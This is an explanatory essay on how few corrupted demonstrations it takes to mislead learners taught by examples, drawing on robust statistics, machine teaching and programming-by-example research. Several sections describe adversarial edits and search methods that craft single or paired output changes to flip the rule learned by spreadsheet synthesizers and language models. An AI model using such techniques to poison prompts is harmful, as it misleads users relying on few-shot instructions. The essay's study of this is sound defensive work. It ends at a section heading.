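# How many bad examples it takes to mislead a system taught by a handful of examples

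## How can a handful of examples be treated as an estimate, and when does an estimate break down?

People often tell an AI system what they want by showing it a few examples. A landlord, say, pastes five old messages from tenants into a chat window, marks each one "urgent" or "can wait", and adds a new message for the system to sort. Such sets usually have only three to eight examples, because somebody has to write and check each one. With five examples, one mistake makes a fifth of the evidence wrong. Since the 1960s, statisticians in a field called robust statistics have studied how far a conclusion moves when part of the evidence is wrong.

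### Teaching by example as estimation

Sorting the tenants' messages is an example of in-context learning. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) uses this term for a model that learns a new task from a few input-output pairs in its prompt (the text the user gives it), while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. In the review's example, the prompt contains several English phrases with their French translations, and the model then translates a new English phrase. Each pair is a demonstration, and the new phrase is the query.

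A system can also be taught by comparisons. The landlord asks for two draft replies to the same tenant, picks the better one, and does this four or five times. The drafts have no labels of their own, only a record of which draft in each pair was better, so the system has to work out what the chosen drafts have in common, which might be brevity or warmth.

A statistician would see the same problem in both cases. The demonstrations or choices are a sample, and the estimator is whatever rule turns that sample into a conclusion, called the estimate. Here the estimate is a way of behaving, either how to sort any tenant's message or what kind of reply to draft.

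*In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) writes the prompt as x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N, x_{N+1}, where an unknown function f produced each label y from its input x, and the goal is a prediction close to f(x_{N+1}). *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) also replaces the list of k examples with their empirical distribution, which puts a weight of 1/k on each, and treats the model as a single function of that distribution and the query. This function serves every task, and the examples identify the task, whereas in classical statistical learning the analyst fits a separate predictor for each one. Swapping one example for another moves 1/k of the weight, which is the kind of change that robust statistics was built to study.

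The notation represents the examples as a distribution, which discards their order. But a language model reads its examples one after another, and shuffling them can change its answer.

A larger difference from ordinary statistics is that a statistician chooses an estimator with known properties, such as the mean or the median, while a language model's estimator comes from training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model trained on many tasks can learn how far to trust its examples as well as how to fit them, and that it inherits the assumptions in its mix of training tasks. Researchers have a good idea of which estimator training produces in one simple setting. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics*, transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained on linear regression problems matched the error of least squares, the standard method of fitting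 a line. That is good for accuracy on clean data but less good for robustness, because least squares is related to the mean and shares its weakness.

### The breakdown point

One bad example can throw off an estimate that uses the mean. Suppose a manager wants replies of a certain length and shows the system five examples, with 4, 5, 5, 6 and 5 sentences. A system that aims for the mean will write 25/5 = 5 sentences. If someone mistakenly replaces one of the five-sentence replies with a 50-sentence contract, the total rises to 70 and the mean to 14, more than twice the length of any reply the manager chose. The median, the middle value of the sorted list 4, 5, 5, 6, 50, is still 5. Replacing another reply with a second such contract would raise the median to 6 at most, but a third would raise it to 50.

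The breakdown point puts a number on this contrast. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in his doctoral thesis of 1968 and an article of 1971, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave it a simple form for finite samples in 1983; Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace this history and state the definition. Take a sample x of n observations and an estimator T. Then

breakdown point of T at x = (1/n) · min { m : sup |T(y) − T(x)| = ∞ },

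where y ranges over all samples that differ from x in at most m observations. In words: count the fewest observations that an opponent must replace, with any values at all, to drive the estimate past every bound, and divide by n.

Sending just one of n observations to infinity sends the mean to infinity too, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n. The median's breakdown point is ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the half-brackets mean rounding down (Davies and Gather, 2007, *The Breakdown Point*). That gives 3/5 for five observations and 4/8 for eight.

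Some texts instead define the breakdown point as the largest share of bad data that the estimator can tolerate. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, uses this definition, which makes the breakdown point of the mean 0 and that of the median ⌊(n−1)/2⌋/n. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) do the same. The two conventions always differ by one observation. This difference is negligible with a thousand data points, but for the manager's five replies it changes the median's breakdown point from 3/5 to 2/5.

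No reply is infinitely long, but Davies and Gather defend using infinity to define breakdown because it is simpler than choosing a large number that everyone would have to agree on. They compare it to taking a derivative, which is also a limit and still describes what a function does over small finite steps. Their defence holds for the mean and the median, whose breakdown points of 1/n and one half do describe how they behave on real samples.

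### The influence function

The breakdown point records when an estimate collapses and leaves out how much it bends before that. The influence function covers the bending. Take a population with distribution F, shift a tiny share t of its weight onto a single point x, and ask how fast the estimate moves:

IF(x; T, F) = lim (t→0) [ T((1−t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F) ] / t,

where Δₓ is the distribution that puts all its weight on x. Loh works out both of the standard cases. For the mean the influence of x is x minus the mean, so it grows without limit as x moves away. For the median it is sign(x − med)/(2f(med)), where med is the median and f(med) is the density of the population there. An observation just above the median thus has as much influence as one a million units above it.

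The sensitivity curve does the same for an actual sample. It is the change in the estimate when one observation x is added to the n already there, multiplied by n + 1. For the mean, this is exactly x minus the original sample mean. Adding a 50 to the manager's original five replies moves the mean from 5 to 12.5, and 7.5 × 6 = 45 = 50 − 5. For the median of those five replies, the curve is always zero, because no single added reply, of any length, moves the median from 5. Researchers now compute related measures for the examples in a prompt.

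In Huber's comparison to a bridge, the influence function describes how the bridge responds to the slightest load, and the breakdown point is the load at which it falls. The textbook by Hampel and colleagues, a page of which Loh reproduces, gives a rule of thumb for simple estimators of a central value. Extrapolating from the influence function is quite accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to about half of it. For an estimator with a breakdown point of about one half, such as the median, those limits are about one eighth and one quarter of the sample. One bad example in eight therefore reaches the first limit, and one in four reaches the second. With three examples, the smallest possible change is a third of the data, which is beyond the usable range, so the influence function is only a rough guide.

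### From numbers to behaviours

Most behaviours cannot vary without limit. A message, for example, is either urgent or it can wait. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* notes that an estimator whose values stay within a bounded, closed set trivially has a breakdown point of 1. Suppose the manager's software accepts only replies of one to seven sentences. The mean of five examples can never leave that range, so on the classical definition it never breaks down, even if all five examples are wrong. Yet one bad example can pull the mean from 5 down to 4, and three can pull it down to 2.4.

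Ke and Avella Medina (2026) fix this in *The Threshold Breakdown Point* by counting how many observations an opponent must change to move the result by at least a stated amount η. Their definition replaces "infinity" in the classical one with "at least η", and letting η grow without limit recovers the original. On the capped form, the mean of the five replies has a threshold breakdown point of 1/5 for a shift of one sentence and 3/5 for a shift of two. Without any cap, two replacements can move the median by one sentence, so its threshold breakdown point for that shift is 2/5, lower than its classical breakdown point of 3/5.

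The same paper covers decisions with only two outcomes, building on work by Zhang in 1996. The breakdown point of a test is the smallest share of the data that someone must change to reverse its result. The paper's example is a trial of 21 men, 10 of whom took calcium and 11 a placebo, to see whether calcium lowers blood pressure. In the original data, the effect is not significant. Changing one man's reading reverses that result at the usual 5% level, even though the analysis uses a fitting method that limits the influence of outliers. At the much stricter 0.1% level, changing one reading is not enough, because the original result is further from that threshold.

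A breakdown point of this sort therefore depends on both the estimator and the sample. If a system sorts messages about leaks by majority vote, and the landlord has marked four such messages urgent and one not, relabelling two messages reverses the vote. If the marks are three to two, relabelling one is enough. Even the classical definition can depend on the sample in this way, as Davies and Gather show in their 2007 paper. Their example uses the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread known for resisting bad data, which is the median distance of the observations from their own median. In their sample of eleven numbers, five are equal to 1.3. Changing a single observation from 1.0 to 1.3 makes more than half the numbers equal, so the measured spread drops to zero, which statisticians count as a breakdown. Because 1.3 was already the most common value in the sample, a check that looks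 only for strange examples would miss the change.

Comparisons teach an order of preference, so they need yet another version of the breakdown point. Werner (2021), in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, notes that many fitting methods penalise large coefficients. The penalty keeps the coefficients finite whatever the data, so by the classical breakdown point these methods never fail. For classifiers that draw a straight boundary between two classes, Werner describes an existing substitute called the angular breakdown point. It is the smallest share of bad data that can turn the boundary through at least a right angle, after which the boundary is of little use for telling the classes apart. For rankings, Werner proposes the smallest share that can reverse the sign of every relevant coefficient, which may turn the whole order upside down. A reversed ranking is worse than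 a random one, because a system that has learned a person's tastes backwards will reliably offer what the person likes least, while a confused system would be right some of the time.

For a taught behaviour, the breakdown point is the smallest share of the examples that someone must replace either to change the answer to a given query or to push the loss above a stated limit. The loss measures how badly the system does on the queries that matter. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) defines a measure similar to the loss version, the fewest points that someone must add to a dataset to spoil an estimator's guaranteed performance. It does so because the standard breakdown point does not guarantee that the estimator is any good.

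### The ceiling of one half

The usual view is that no estimator can withstand the corruption of half its data, since nobody could then tell the good half from the bad. Davies and Gather showed in 2005 that this limit depends on a symmetry they call equivariance. An estimator of a central value is equivariant under translation if adding a constant to every observation adds the same constant to the estimate. For example, if every sample reply becomes two sentences longer, the target length also increases by two sentences.

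The proof uses the sample 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ, with λ enormous. An opponent could have produced it by moving half of a sample from near 1.5 upwards, or half of a sample from near 1.5 + λ downwards. An estimator that tolerates the corruption of half its data must stay near 1.5 in the first case and, by the symmetry, near 1.5 + λ in the second. It can't do both, because the sample is the same in both cases and gets only one estimate.

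The argument depends entirely on the symmetry. If the manager's system knows in advance that no reply should exceed ten sentences, it can cap its estimate at ten, and no number of pasted contracts can push it higher. Davies and Gather use the same approach to estimate the slope of a line, clipping the least-squares slope to lie between −n and n. Their estimator still converges on the truth as data accumulate, and its breakdown point is 1. They knew of no problem without equivariance in which anyone had proved an upper limit below 1 on the breakdown point for a reasonable class of estimators. They also point out that good data can be recovered even when they are a small minority, for instance when a few points lie almost exactly on a straight line amid 99% noise.

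Behaviours seldom have this symmetry, since adding a constant to a label like "urgent" means nothing. The nearest equivalent is to swap the two labels throughout. That swap is the natural symmetry when estimating the probability of a yes or a no, and Davies and Gather cite a proof that a breakdown point of 1 is attainable in that case. One half is therefore not a fixed limit for demonstrations, and a system with prior knowledge of what people usually want can tolerate more than half of its examples being bad.

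A breakdown point of one half is not guaranteed either. Consider an estimator of the centre of a set of points whose estimate must stretch, turn and shift along with the plane. For three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the estimate has to be the middle of the triangle. If one corner is moved away, the estimate must move too, so for these three points no estimator of this kind can have a breakdown point above 1/3, or one observation out of three.

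A breakdown point of 1 is also easy to achieve. The rule "always write five sentences, whatever the examples" has one, and Davies and Gather observe that in logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, an estimator that always answers zero passes the symmetry test as well. Bad examples can't mislead such a system because it learns nothing from any examples. Counting only changed answers makes it look perfectly robust, so the version with a loss limit is better wherever somebody can say what good behaviour would be. On most tasks, a system that ignores its examples exceeds that limit before any of them are corrupted.

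### What counts as a change

The definitions so far let an opponent replace examples, but an opponent can also add or delete them. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) defines all three for a fixed budget η. The opponent may change up to ηn of the n points, remove up to ηn, or add up to nη/(1−η), so that the added points make up at most a share η of the enlarged set. Among everyday mistakes, a wrong label is a replacement, a case that nobody thought to include is a deletion, and a stray example left over from an earlier prompt is an addition.

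In a vote, replacing an example with its opposite changes the lead by twice as much as deleting or adding one, because it does both at once. Suppose five of eight examples favour one answer and three favour another. Deleting one of the five, or adding one to the other side, cuts the lead from two to one. Replacing one of the five with its opposite produces a tie.

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) compares the three kinds of opponent when the task is to decide which of two known distributions produced the data, and finds them equally powerful up to constant factors. Up to a constant factor, a test needs no more data against an opponent who can replace a share ε than against one who can add a share 2ε, and in general the 2 cannot be made smaller. This factor of two in the bad share matters little in a sample of ten thousand,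 but among eight examples it is the difference between one bad example and two.

Even in a large sample, a conclusion can depend on a small fraction of the data. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, showed that removing less than 1% of the data reverses some findings of prominent economics studies. This can happen even when none of the data are false.

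The harm done by bad examples can also depend on who changes them and what that person knows. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) ranks the possibilities by severity. In the mildest, Huber's model, each bad point comes independently from a fixed bad source, much as typing errors do. An oblivious opponent can coordinate the bad points but must choose them before seeing the sample. An adaptive opponent reads the sample first and then picks which points to alter. How much this helps depends on the problem. Vallinayagam and colleagues found that it gives the opponent almost no advantage when the task is to choose between two known distributions, but for testing a mean, the 2023 paper reports sharp separations between the oblivious and adaptive cases. Neither result should reassure someone with five examples. The first relies on concentration inequalities, which describe how averages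 settle down in large samples, and five examples are too few for that. Someone who reads five demonstrations may see that only one of them distinguishes between two readings of the task, and change that one.

The odd example may also be correct. Perhaps the manager really once sent a 50-sentence reply to a customer with an unusual complaint. That reply would be an atypical example, correct but unlike the cases in which the system will be used, whereas the pasted contract was a corrupted example. Both affect the mean in the same way. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* that correct demonstrations can also lower accuracy in experiments with language models.

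### Why a handful is different

Suppose that 5% of the examples people write are bad and that the errors are independent. The chance that all the examples in a set of eight are good is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so about 34% of such sets contain at least one bad example. The chance of four or more bad examples, enough to break a median, is only about 0.04%.

| Number of examples | Chance of at least one bad | Bad examples needed to break the median | Chance of that many or more |
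|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 2 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 3 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 34% | 4 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 64% | 10 | about 1 in 90 million |

With eight examples, a system that one bad example can break will fail about nine hundred times as often as one that breaks only when at least half are bad. Few other design choices make so large a difference. The table also shows that the median gives less protection when there are fewer examples. With twenty examples it is practically immune to random error, but with three it fails about once in 140 sets, and no rule for combining three numbers can do much better without some prior idea of the answer.

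A larger set of examples is more likely to include a bad one, but when outputs are bounded, each bad example can shift the average less. On the form that accepts one to seven sentences, a single example can shift the mean of n replies by at most 6/n sentences, which is 2 sentences for three examples and 0.006 for a thousand. In a set of eight, a single bad example makes up 12.5% of the data.

All of this assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic. One person usually writes the whole set, and if that person has misunderstood the task, every example may contain the same mistake. If someone plants bad examples deliberately, the percentages don't apply, and only the number of bad examples matters.

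### Two ways to fail

A system can end up with the wrong behaviour after one bad example for two different reasons, and small sets of numbers illustrate both.

Suppose someone wants to teach doubling and writes three demonstrations: 0 gives 0, 2 gives 4, and 3 gives 6. Squaring also fits the first two, so only the last example tells the rules apart. The margin, which is the number of examples on which the two rules disagree, is therefore one. If a mistake changes that example to "3 gives 9", all three demonstrations fit squaring, and someone who wanted to teach squaring might have written the same set. A system that then answers 25 for 5 has reasoned correctly from the examples it was given. Any learner, however capable, that would learn squaring from this set when squaring was wanted will also be misled by it when doubling was wanted. The remedy is to choose better examples, with more of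 them telling the two rules apart.

If a learner sees five demonstrations of doubling, for the inputs 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the last is corrupted so that 7 gives 49, four examples contradict squaring and one contradicts doubling. Unless errors are more common than correct answers, the intended rule is clearly doubling. A learner that still answers 64 for 8 has followed the corrupted example, and the fault lies with the learner rather than the examples. Language models sometimes make this mistake. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested models with one corrupted demonstration among correct ones. On a task of inferring an operator, the rule behind the corrupted example accounted for 81% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-4B and 71% of those from Llama-3.2-3B, both small models.

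The breakdown point distinguishes the two failures. With the three demonstrations, replacing one misleads every learner that is open to both rules, so none of them can have a breakdown point above 1/3. With the five, a learner that followed the majority would not be misled until the third replacement, which gives it a breakdown point of 3/5. A learner misled by the first replacement has a breakdown point of 1/5, and the difference is due entirely to the learner.

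## When is a set of examples so thin that one change misleads any learner?

In the set "0 gives 0, 2 gives 4, 3 gives 6", changing the 6 to a 9 was enough to turn doubling into squaring, because the first two examples fit both rules. Whether a set is this thin depends on which other rules fit most of it. Nobody can list every rule that a language model might consider, but researchers can make such a list in programming by example, where a system writes a short program from a few inputs and the outputs that a user wants for them. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes a tool of this kind, which later became Flash Fill in Microsoft Excel. Gulwani had found that people who asked for text formulas on online help forums mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples, and built the tool to try to replace the experts who answered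 them.

### The rules that fit

The version space is the set of all rules that agree with every example. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) defines it as

H(Z) = { h ∈ H : h(x) = y for every example (x, y) in Z },

where H contains the rules that the learner can consider and Z contains the examples. Adding an example can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

An enormous number of rules usually fit a single example. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who wants to put "Mr." before each name in a column and gives one example, "Roger" to "Mr. Roger". More than ten million programs in Flash Fill's language fit that example. Some of them copy the "r" in "Mr." from the end of "Roger", so they would turn "Simon" into "Mn. Simon".

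Many of the surplus programs do no harm, because a rival program matters only if it disagrees with the intended one on an input that somebody will use. In one of Gulwani's forum cases, a user wanted to pull phone numbers out of longer strings. A program that looks for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters does this, and so does one that requires the characters to be digits. The two may give the same result on every row of the user's spreadsheet.

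### The margin

Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, begin with a set of two examples:

- Ada Lovelace gives Ada
- Grace Hopper gives Grace

Suppose a system is given two examples, each with a name as input, and the intended rule is "take the first word". A rival rule, "take the second word", gets both examples wrong. If someone changes the second output to "Hopper", each rule fits one example and misses the other, so the system has to break a tie. If it picks the rival, it will answer "Turing" for Alan Turing. The altered example doesn't look suspicious, since "Hopper" is one of the words in the name.

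In symbols, the margin between two rules p and q is

μ(p, q) = number of examples i with p(xᵢ) ≠ q(xᵢ).

For the two word rules, the margin is 2. An example on which both rules give the same output adds nothing to the margin, no matter how carefully someone has checked it.

Each rival rule has its own margin. "Take the shorter word" also fits both of the original examples, because Ada is shorter than Lovelace and Grace is shorter than Hopper. Its margin is therefore zero, so a learner could adopt it even if the examples contain no mistakes, and would then answer "Johnson" for Katherine Johnson. A spreadsheet tool whose language can't compare word lengths can't learn this rule, but a language model might. Expanding the set of possible rules can lower the smallest margin but never raise it, because it adds rivals and removes none.

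Si and Zhang's main theorem says how many changes it takes for a given rival to win. Their system ranks rules first by the number of examples they get wrong, then by simplicity, and finally by a fixed order that settles any remaining ties. Suppose an opponent takes k of the μ examples that separate the two rules and changes their outputs to the ones the rival would give. The intended rule now gets k examples wrong and the rival gets μ − k wrong. The rival wins if μ − k is smaller than k, or if the two are equal and the rival is simpler or comes first in the fixed order. The threshold is thus about half the margin, and its exact value depends on ties:

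| Margin | Changes needed if the intended rule wins ties | Changes needed if the rival wins ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

### Why a cleverer learner would not help

The table describes one kind of system, but a second result of Si and Zhang, the ambiguity bound, shows that no system can always avoid the right-hand column by breaking ties correctly. The altered set, in which Ada Lovelace gives Ada and Grace Hopper gives Hopper, could equally have come from a person who wanted first words and made a mistake in the second row or from a person who wanted second words and made a mistake in the first. The learner receives the same two rows in both cases and can give only one answer, so its answer is wrong for one of them.

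The same argument works for k changes. If two rules disagree on at most 2k of the examples, some altered set is within k changes of the correct examples for each rule. Given that set, any deterministic learner, whether a spreadsheet tool, a language model or a careful person, must get at least one of the two cases wrong. A learner that picks at random will still fail some of the time in at least one of them. Davies and Gather's proof of the one-half ceiling also relied on a single sample that could have arisen in two ways.

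A margin of 2k + 1 is enough to avoid the bound. After any k changes, the intended rule gets at most k examples wrong. The rival started with at least 2k + 1 wrong, and k changes can repair at most k of them, so it still gets at least k + 1 wrong. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors will therefore pick the intended one. A set of examples needs a margin of at least 2k + 1 against every rival to withstand k changed outputs, which means a margin of 3 for one bad example and 5 for two.

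The same principle applies to error-correcting codes. A simple code sends 111 for yes and 000 for no. The two codewords differ in three places, so if noise flips one digit, the received word is still closer to the one that was sent. If noise flips two, the receiver decodes the wrong answer. In teaching by example, the list of outputs that a rule gives corresponds to the codeword. An engineer can choose the codewords directly, but a teacher can choose only the inputs, which determine how many outputs differ between the rules.

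Coding theory also distinguishes correcting an error from noticing one, which is easier. With a distance of d, the receiver can notice up to d − 1 errors. When the margin is 2 and one output changes, each rule makes one mistake. A learner that considers only those two rules can tell that something is wrong, but not which row was changed. When the margin is 1, the same change leaves the rival with no mistakes, so the learner has no reason to suspect an error.

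Gulwani's tool already had a check for noticeable errors. In one test the user wanted names in the form "Otis, D." and "Mary, L.", but typed "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones. One program fit the other two rows, and the tool found no condition that would justify treating Kimberly's row differently, so it set that row aside and asked whether the user had meant "Kimberly, J.". The "Hopper" edit leaves such a check with much less evidence, because there are only two rows and a simple rule fits either one when the other is set aside.

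A recent proof in a different branch of learning theory gives the same number. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, study a learner that reads an endless stream of pairs and knows only that exactly one item in each pair belongs to a hidden category. Every member of the category appears eventually, and up to k of the pairs may be false. If neither of two candidate categories contains the other, the learner can be sure of eventually telling them apart only if together they cover every item and share at least 2k + 1 items. This again follows from counting errors, because when the two categories cover every item, any pair that includes a shared item is false for at least one of them. An opponent allowed k false pairs under each category can therefore cover at most 2k shared items.

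Li and colleagues also give a case in which even an endless supply of examples is not enough. Suppose the category contains everything except one unknown item, and the learner sees only examples of what belongs, one of which may be wrong. A stream that lists every item exactly once contains exactly one error, whichever item is the exception, so no learner can find the exception from it. The learner can find it if the examples are pairs instead, because every true pair must include the exceptional item, so the learner can recognize a false pair as the one that lacks it. So the number of examples matters less than how many of them distinguish between the possible rules.

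### The cost of economy

People who teach by example naturally want to write as few examples as possible. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, worked out how few a perfect teacher needs. They call a list of labelled examples a teaching sequence for a rule c if c is the only rule in the class C that fits the whole list. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for its hardest rule:

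TD(C) = max over c in C of ( min over teaching sequences T for c of |T| ).

One result covers rectangular boxes on a grid of whole numbers. Teaching a box in d dimensions takes 2 + 2d examples, so a range of numbers, which is a one-dimensional box, takes four. To teach a system to accept orders of 10 to 20 units, a teacher can show that 10 and 20 are acceptable and that 9 and 21 are not. If the system knows that the rule is a range, only 10 to 20 fits these four examples.

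They also leave no room for error. Each example in a smallest possible teaching set must be the only one that excludes some rival, since otherwise the teacher could drop it. The margin against that rival is therefore exactly 1, so by the 2k + 1 rule, the set is not guaranteed to withstand even one change. If someone marks 21 as acceptable, the examples fit the ranges 10 to 21, 10 to 30 and 10 to 1,000, because no other example set an upper limit. When the answers are only yes or no, flipping any label in the set makes at least one rival fit perfectly, so an opponent doesn't need to choose carefully.

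Goldman and Kearns also proved that finding the shortest teaching sequence is the same problem as set cover, a standard problem in computer science. Each input covers the rivals it would exclude, and the teacher needs the fewest inputs that together cover all the rivals. To guard against k changes, the teacher must cover each rival 2k + 1 times instead of once. In the order-size example, "10 to 20" and "10 to 21" disagree only on 21, so 21 has to appear three times to guard against a single change. The same is true of 9, 10 and 20, so the total rises from four examples to twelve. A teacher who accepts an error of one or two units at either end could use neighbouring values instead of repeats, for example 18, 19 and 20 as acceptable and 21, 22 and 23 as not. Any upper limit that is off by three units or more then disagrees with at least three examples.

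One wrong label can mislead a learner even when the set of examples is large. Goldman and Kearns describe a class made up of the rule "everything is acceptable" and, for each input, a rival rule that rejects only that input. To teach that everything is acceptable, the teacher has to show every input, because each example is the only evidence against one rival. With a hundred inputs, that takes a hundred examples, and a single wrong label makes one of the rivals fit all of them.

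Commercial tools reduce the number of examples needed in a different way, by guessing which of the programs that fit the examples the user wants. Singh and Gulwani trained a ranking function for Flash Fill and tested it on more than 175 tasks from Excel's product team and help forums. They report that it reduced the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48, and that 74% of the tasks took only one. They credit the ranking with making the feature usable for millions of people. But a margin can never be larger than the number of examples, so a task taught with one or two examples always falls short of the margin of 3 that would guarantee recovery from one wrong output. The ranking replaces the missing evidence with a guess about what people usually want, which is often reasonable in a spreadsheet because the user can look down the column and correct a bad result.

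Small teaching sets can also fail when every example is correct, if the learner misreads one of them. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) study learners that sometimes misjudge whether a rule fits an example, as people and language models do. Their simplest case has two rules and two examples, and each example fits one rule but not the other. When checking either rule, the learner makes a mistake 10% of the time on the first example and 20% on the second.

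Telle and colleagues compare two learners. One rejects any rule that seems to contradict an example. The other counts how many examples each rule seems to fit and picks the rule with the highest count. With the first example alone, both learners single out the right rule with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Adding the second example raises the counting learner's chance to 89%. By the same arithmetic, it lowers the other learner's chance of being left with only the right rule to about 71%, because the right rule now has to pass two unreliable checks. The paper proves that extra examples never hurt the counting learner as long as its chance of error is below one half and the same for every rule.

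A larger margin therefore helps only a learner that tolerates some contradiction. A learner that keeps strictly to the version space will discard the intended rule at the first corrupted example that contradicts it. If fifty other examples support the rule, the cause of that failure is the learner's strictness rather than a thin set of examples.

The paper also has evidence that misreading matters in practice. Telle and colleagues first measured how often GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, misjudged divisibility for each number. They then asked it which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 divides a given number. Its error rate was below 10%, and often zero, with numbers it usually judged correctly, but often above 50% with numbers chosen without regard to the earlier measurements. They chose a weak model because stronger ones make almost no mistakes on this task.

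### Testing the threshold

Si and Zhang tested their theorem by attacking example sets for text-processing tasks. Their system writes programs in a small language that can extract words, initials, prefixes and suffixes, change capitalization and join the pieces. For each example, the attacking program builds a pool of replacement outputs. It reruns the system on the altered sets and keeps the change that does the most damage on new inputs.

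Si and Zhang began with eight hand-picked tasks. In each, one chosen edit misled the system and cut its accuracy on new inputs from 100% to zero. Random edits, with 200 trials per task, seldom did so. Typing errors succeeded in 10% of trials, random outputs from the attacker's own pool in 11%, and random edits matched in size to the chosen one in 17%. Because Si and Zhang picked these tasks to be fragile, the result shows that the effect exists but not how common it is. The low rates for random edits may also understate the risk from accidental errors. If the correct output is "Grace", a typing error produces a word that supports no rival rule, but copying from the wrong column produces "Hopper", which does support one.

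The next tests used tasks built to have a known margin, then tasks from SyGuS, a public program synthesis competition. The table gives the number of tasks on which the search found a successful attack on the outputs.

| Tasks | Examples per task | One edit | Two edits | Three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 1 | 5 | 30 of 30 | not reported | not reported |
| Margin 2 | 6 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | not reported |
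| Margin 3 | 7 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | not reported |
| SyGuS | 3 | 1 of 79 | 79 of 79 | not reported |
| SyGuS | 5 | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 66 of 66 |

The tasks with known margins behaved as the theorem predicts. At margin 2, one edit produces a tie, and since one edit misled the system on none of these tasks, the intended rule must have won the ties. If the user had wanted the rival rule instead, one edit would have misled the system. Si and Zhang also generated 30 tasks with five varied examples each and no planned margin, and one edit did not mislead the system on any of them. A set of five examples can therefore be fragile or fairly sturdy, depending on whether the examples separate the intended rule from its rivals.

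Someone who checks a prompt by altering one example at a time could easily conclude that it is safe when two errors of the same kind would break it. A greedy search, which makes the most damaging single edit and then looks for the next, found none of the successful two-edit attacks at margins 2 and 3. The intended rule still comes out ahead after the first edit, so the search can't distinguish a useful first edit from a useless one. A wider search that kept the 32 most promising partial attacks found them all.

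On the SyGuS tasks, editing two of three examples or three of five misled the system every time. The median breaks down at the same shares. The theorem also gives these numbers when a rival rule disagrees with the intended rule on every example, because the margin then equals the number of examples and the attacker needs to edit a majority. Si and Zhang's voting defence protected none of the tasks once the attacker had edited a majority.

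A single edit misled the system on only one task, which was to remove a country's name from the end of a string. After the edit, the system returned the string's first word. These two rules can have disagreed on at most two of the three examples, or one edit would not have been enough. Si and Zhang found this weakness only when they allowed the search 100 replacement outputs per example, after a search with 20 had missed it.

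That history is a reason to be cautious about the zeros in the table. The searches with two and three edits tried only two replacement outputs per example on the SyGuS tasks, so a wider search might find two edits that mislead the system on some of the 66 tasks where this search found none. The language was also small, and Si and Zhang had extended it to handle formats that recur in these tasks, such as names and phone numbers. It could handle only six of 30 further SyGuS tasks, and two edits misled the system on all six.

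The kind of change also mattered. On the 79 tasks with three examples, deleting two examples succeeded on only one task, and adding two also succeeded on only one, while changing two outputs succeeded on all 79. Changing two inputs but not their outputs succeeded on 21. This fits a vote, in which replacing one vote shifts the margin by two, twice as much as adding or removing one.

Playgol, a second public collection, gives a better idea of how ordinary tasks fare. It has 325 tasks with three examples each, and the language could handle 141 of them. Chosen edits to the outputs misled the system on 8 of the 141 (5.7%), while random typing errors misled it in 1.0% of trials. The difference is statistically clear but small. Most of the 141 tasks had no rival in the small language close enough for the attack to succeed. The other 184 tasks needed operations that the language lacks, such as looking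 up a value or deleting part of a string, and a language with those operations would also contain more rivals.

### The same edit in a prompt

Language models can consider far more rules than a small spreadsheet language can express. Si and Zhang gave several of them 20 tasks with a margin of 1, each in two versions, one with correct examples and one with a single chosen output changed. Each prompt was a separate request, so no model could compare the two versions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave the intended answer on all 20 tasks when the examples were correct and on none when one output was changed.

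As in the doubling set, the changed output makes the rival rule fit every example, so a careful person who saw only the altered prompt would also score zero. These results therefore don't show that the models reasoned badly. The scores count as failures only because the experimenters knew which rule the original examples were meant to teach.

The results for weaker models support this reading. Every model that scored 100% with correct examples dropped to 0% with the altered ones, including two mid-sized versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming. The smallest version scored 50% with correct examples and fell to 25%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, in one of two set-ups, fell from 65% to 35%. The models that were best at finding the rule in the examples were also misled the most when the examples pointed to a different rule, which is the opposite of what we would expect if poor reasoning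 were the cause.

Twenty tasks built to be fragile can't show how often real prompts have this weakness, and Si and Zhang present the test only as a check that their result carries over from spreadsheet tools. The test also doesn't cover prompts in which most of the examples still contradict the rival rule. But for prompts with a margin of 1, a more capable model would have no more evidence. It could keep to the intended rule only if it had a reason, from outside the examples, to think that a mistake in one of them was more likely than the rival rule.

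## How much should one odd example count for a learner that reasons by probability?

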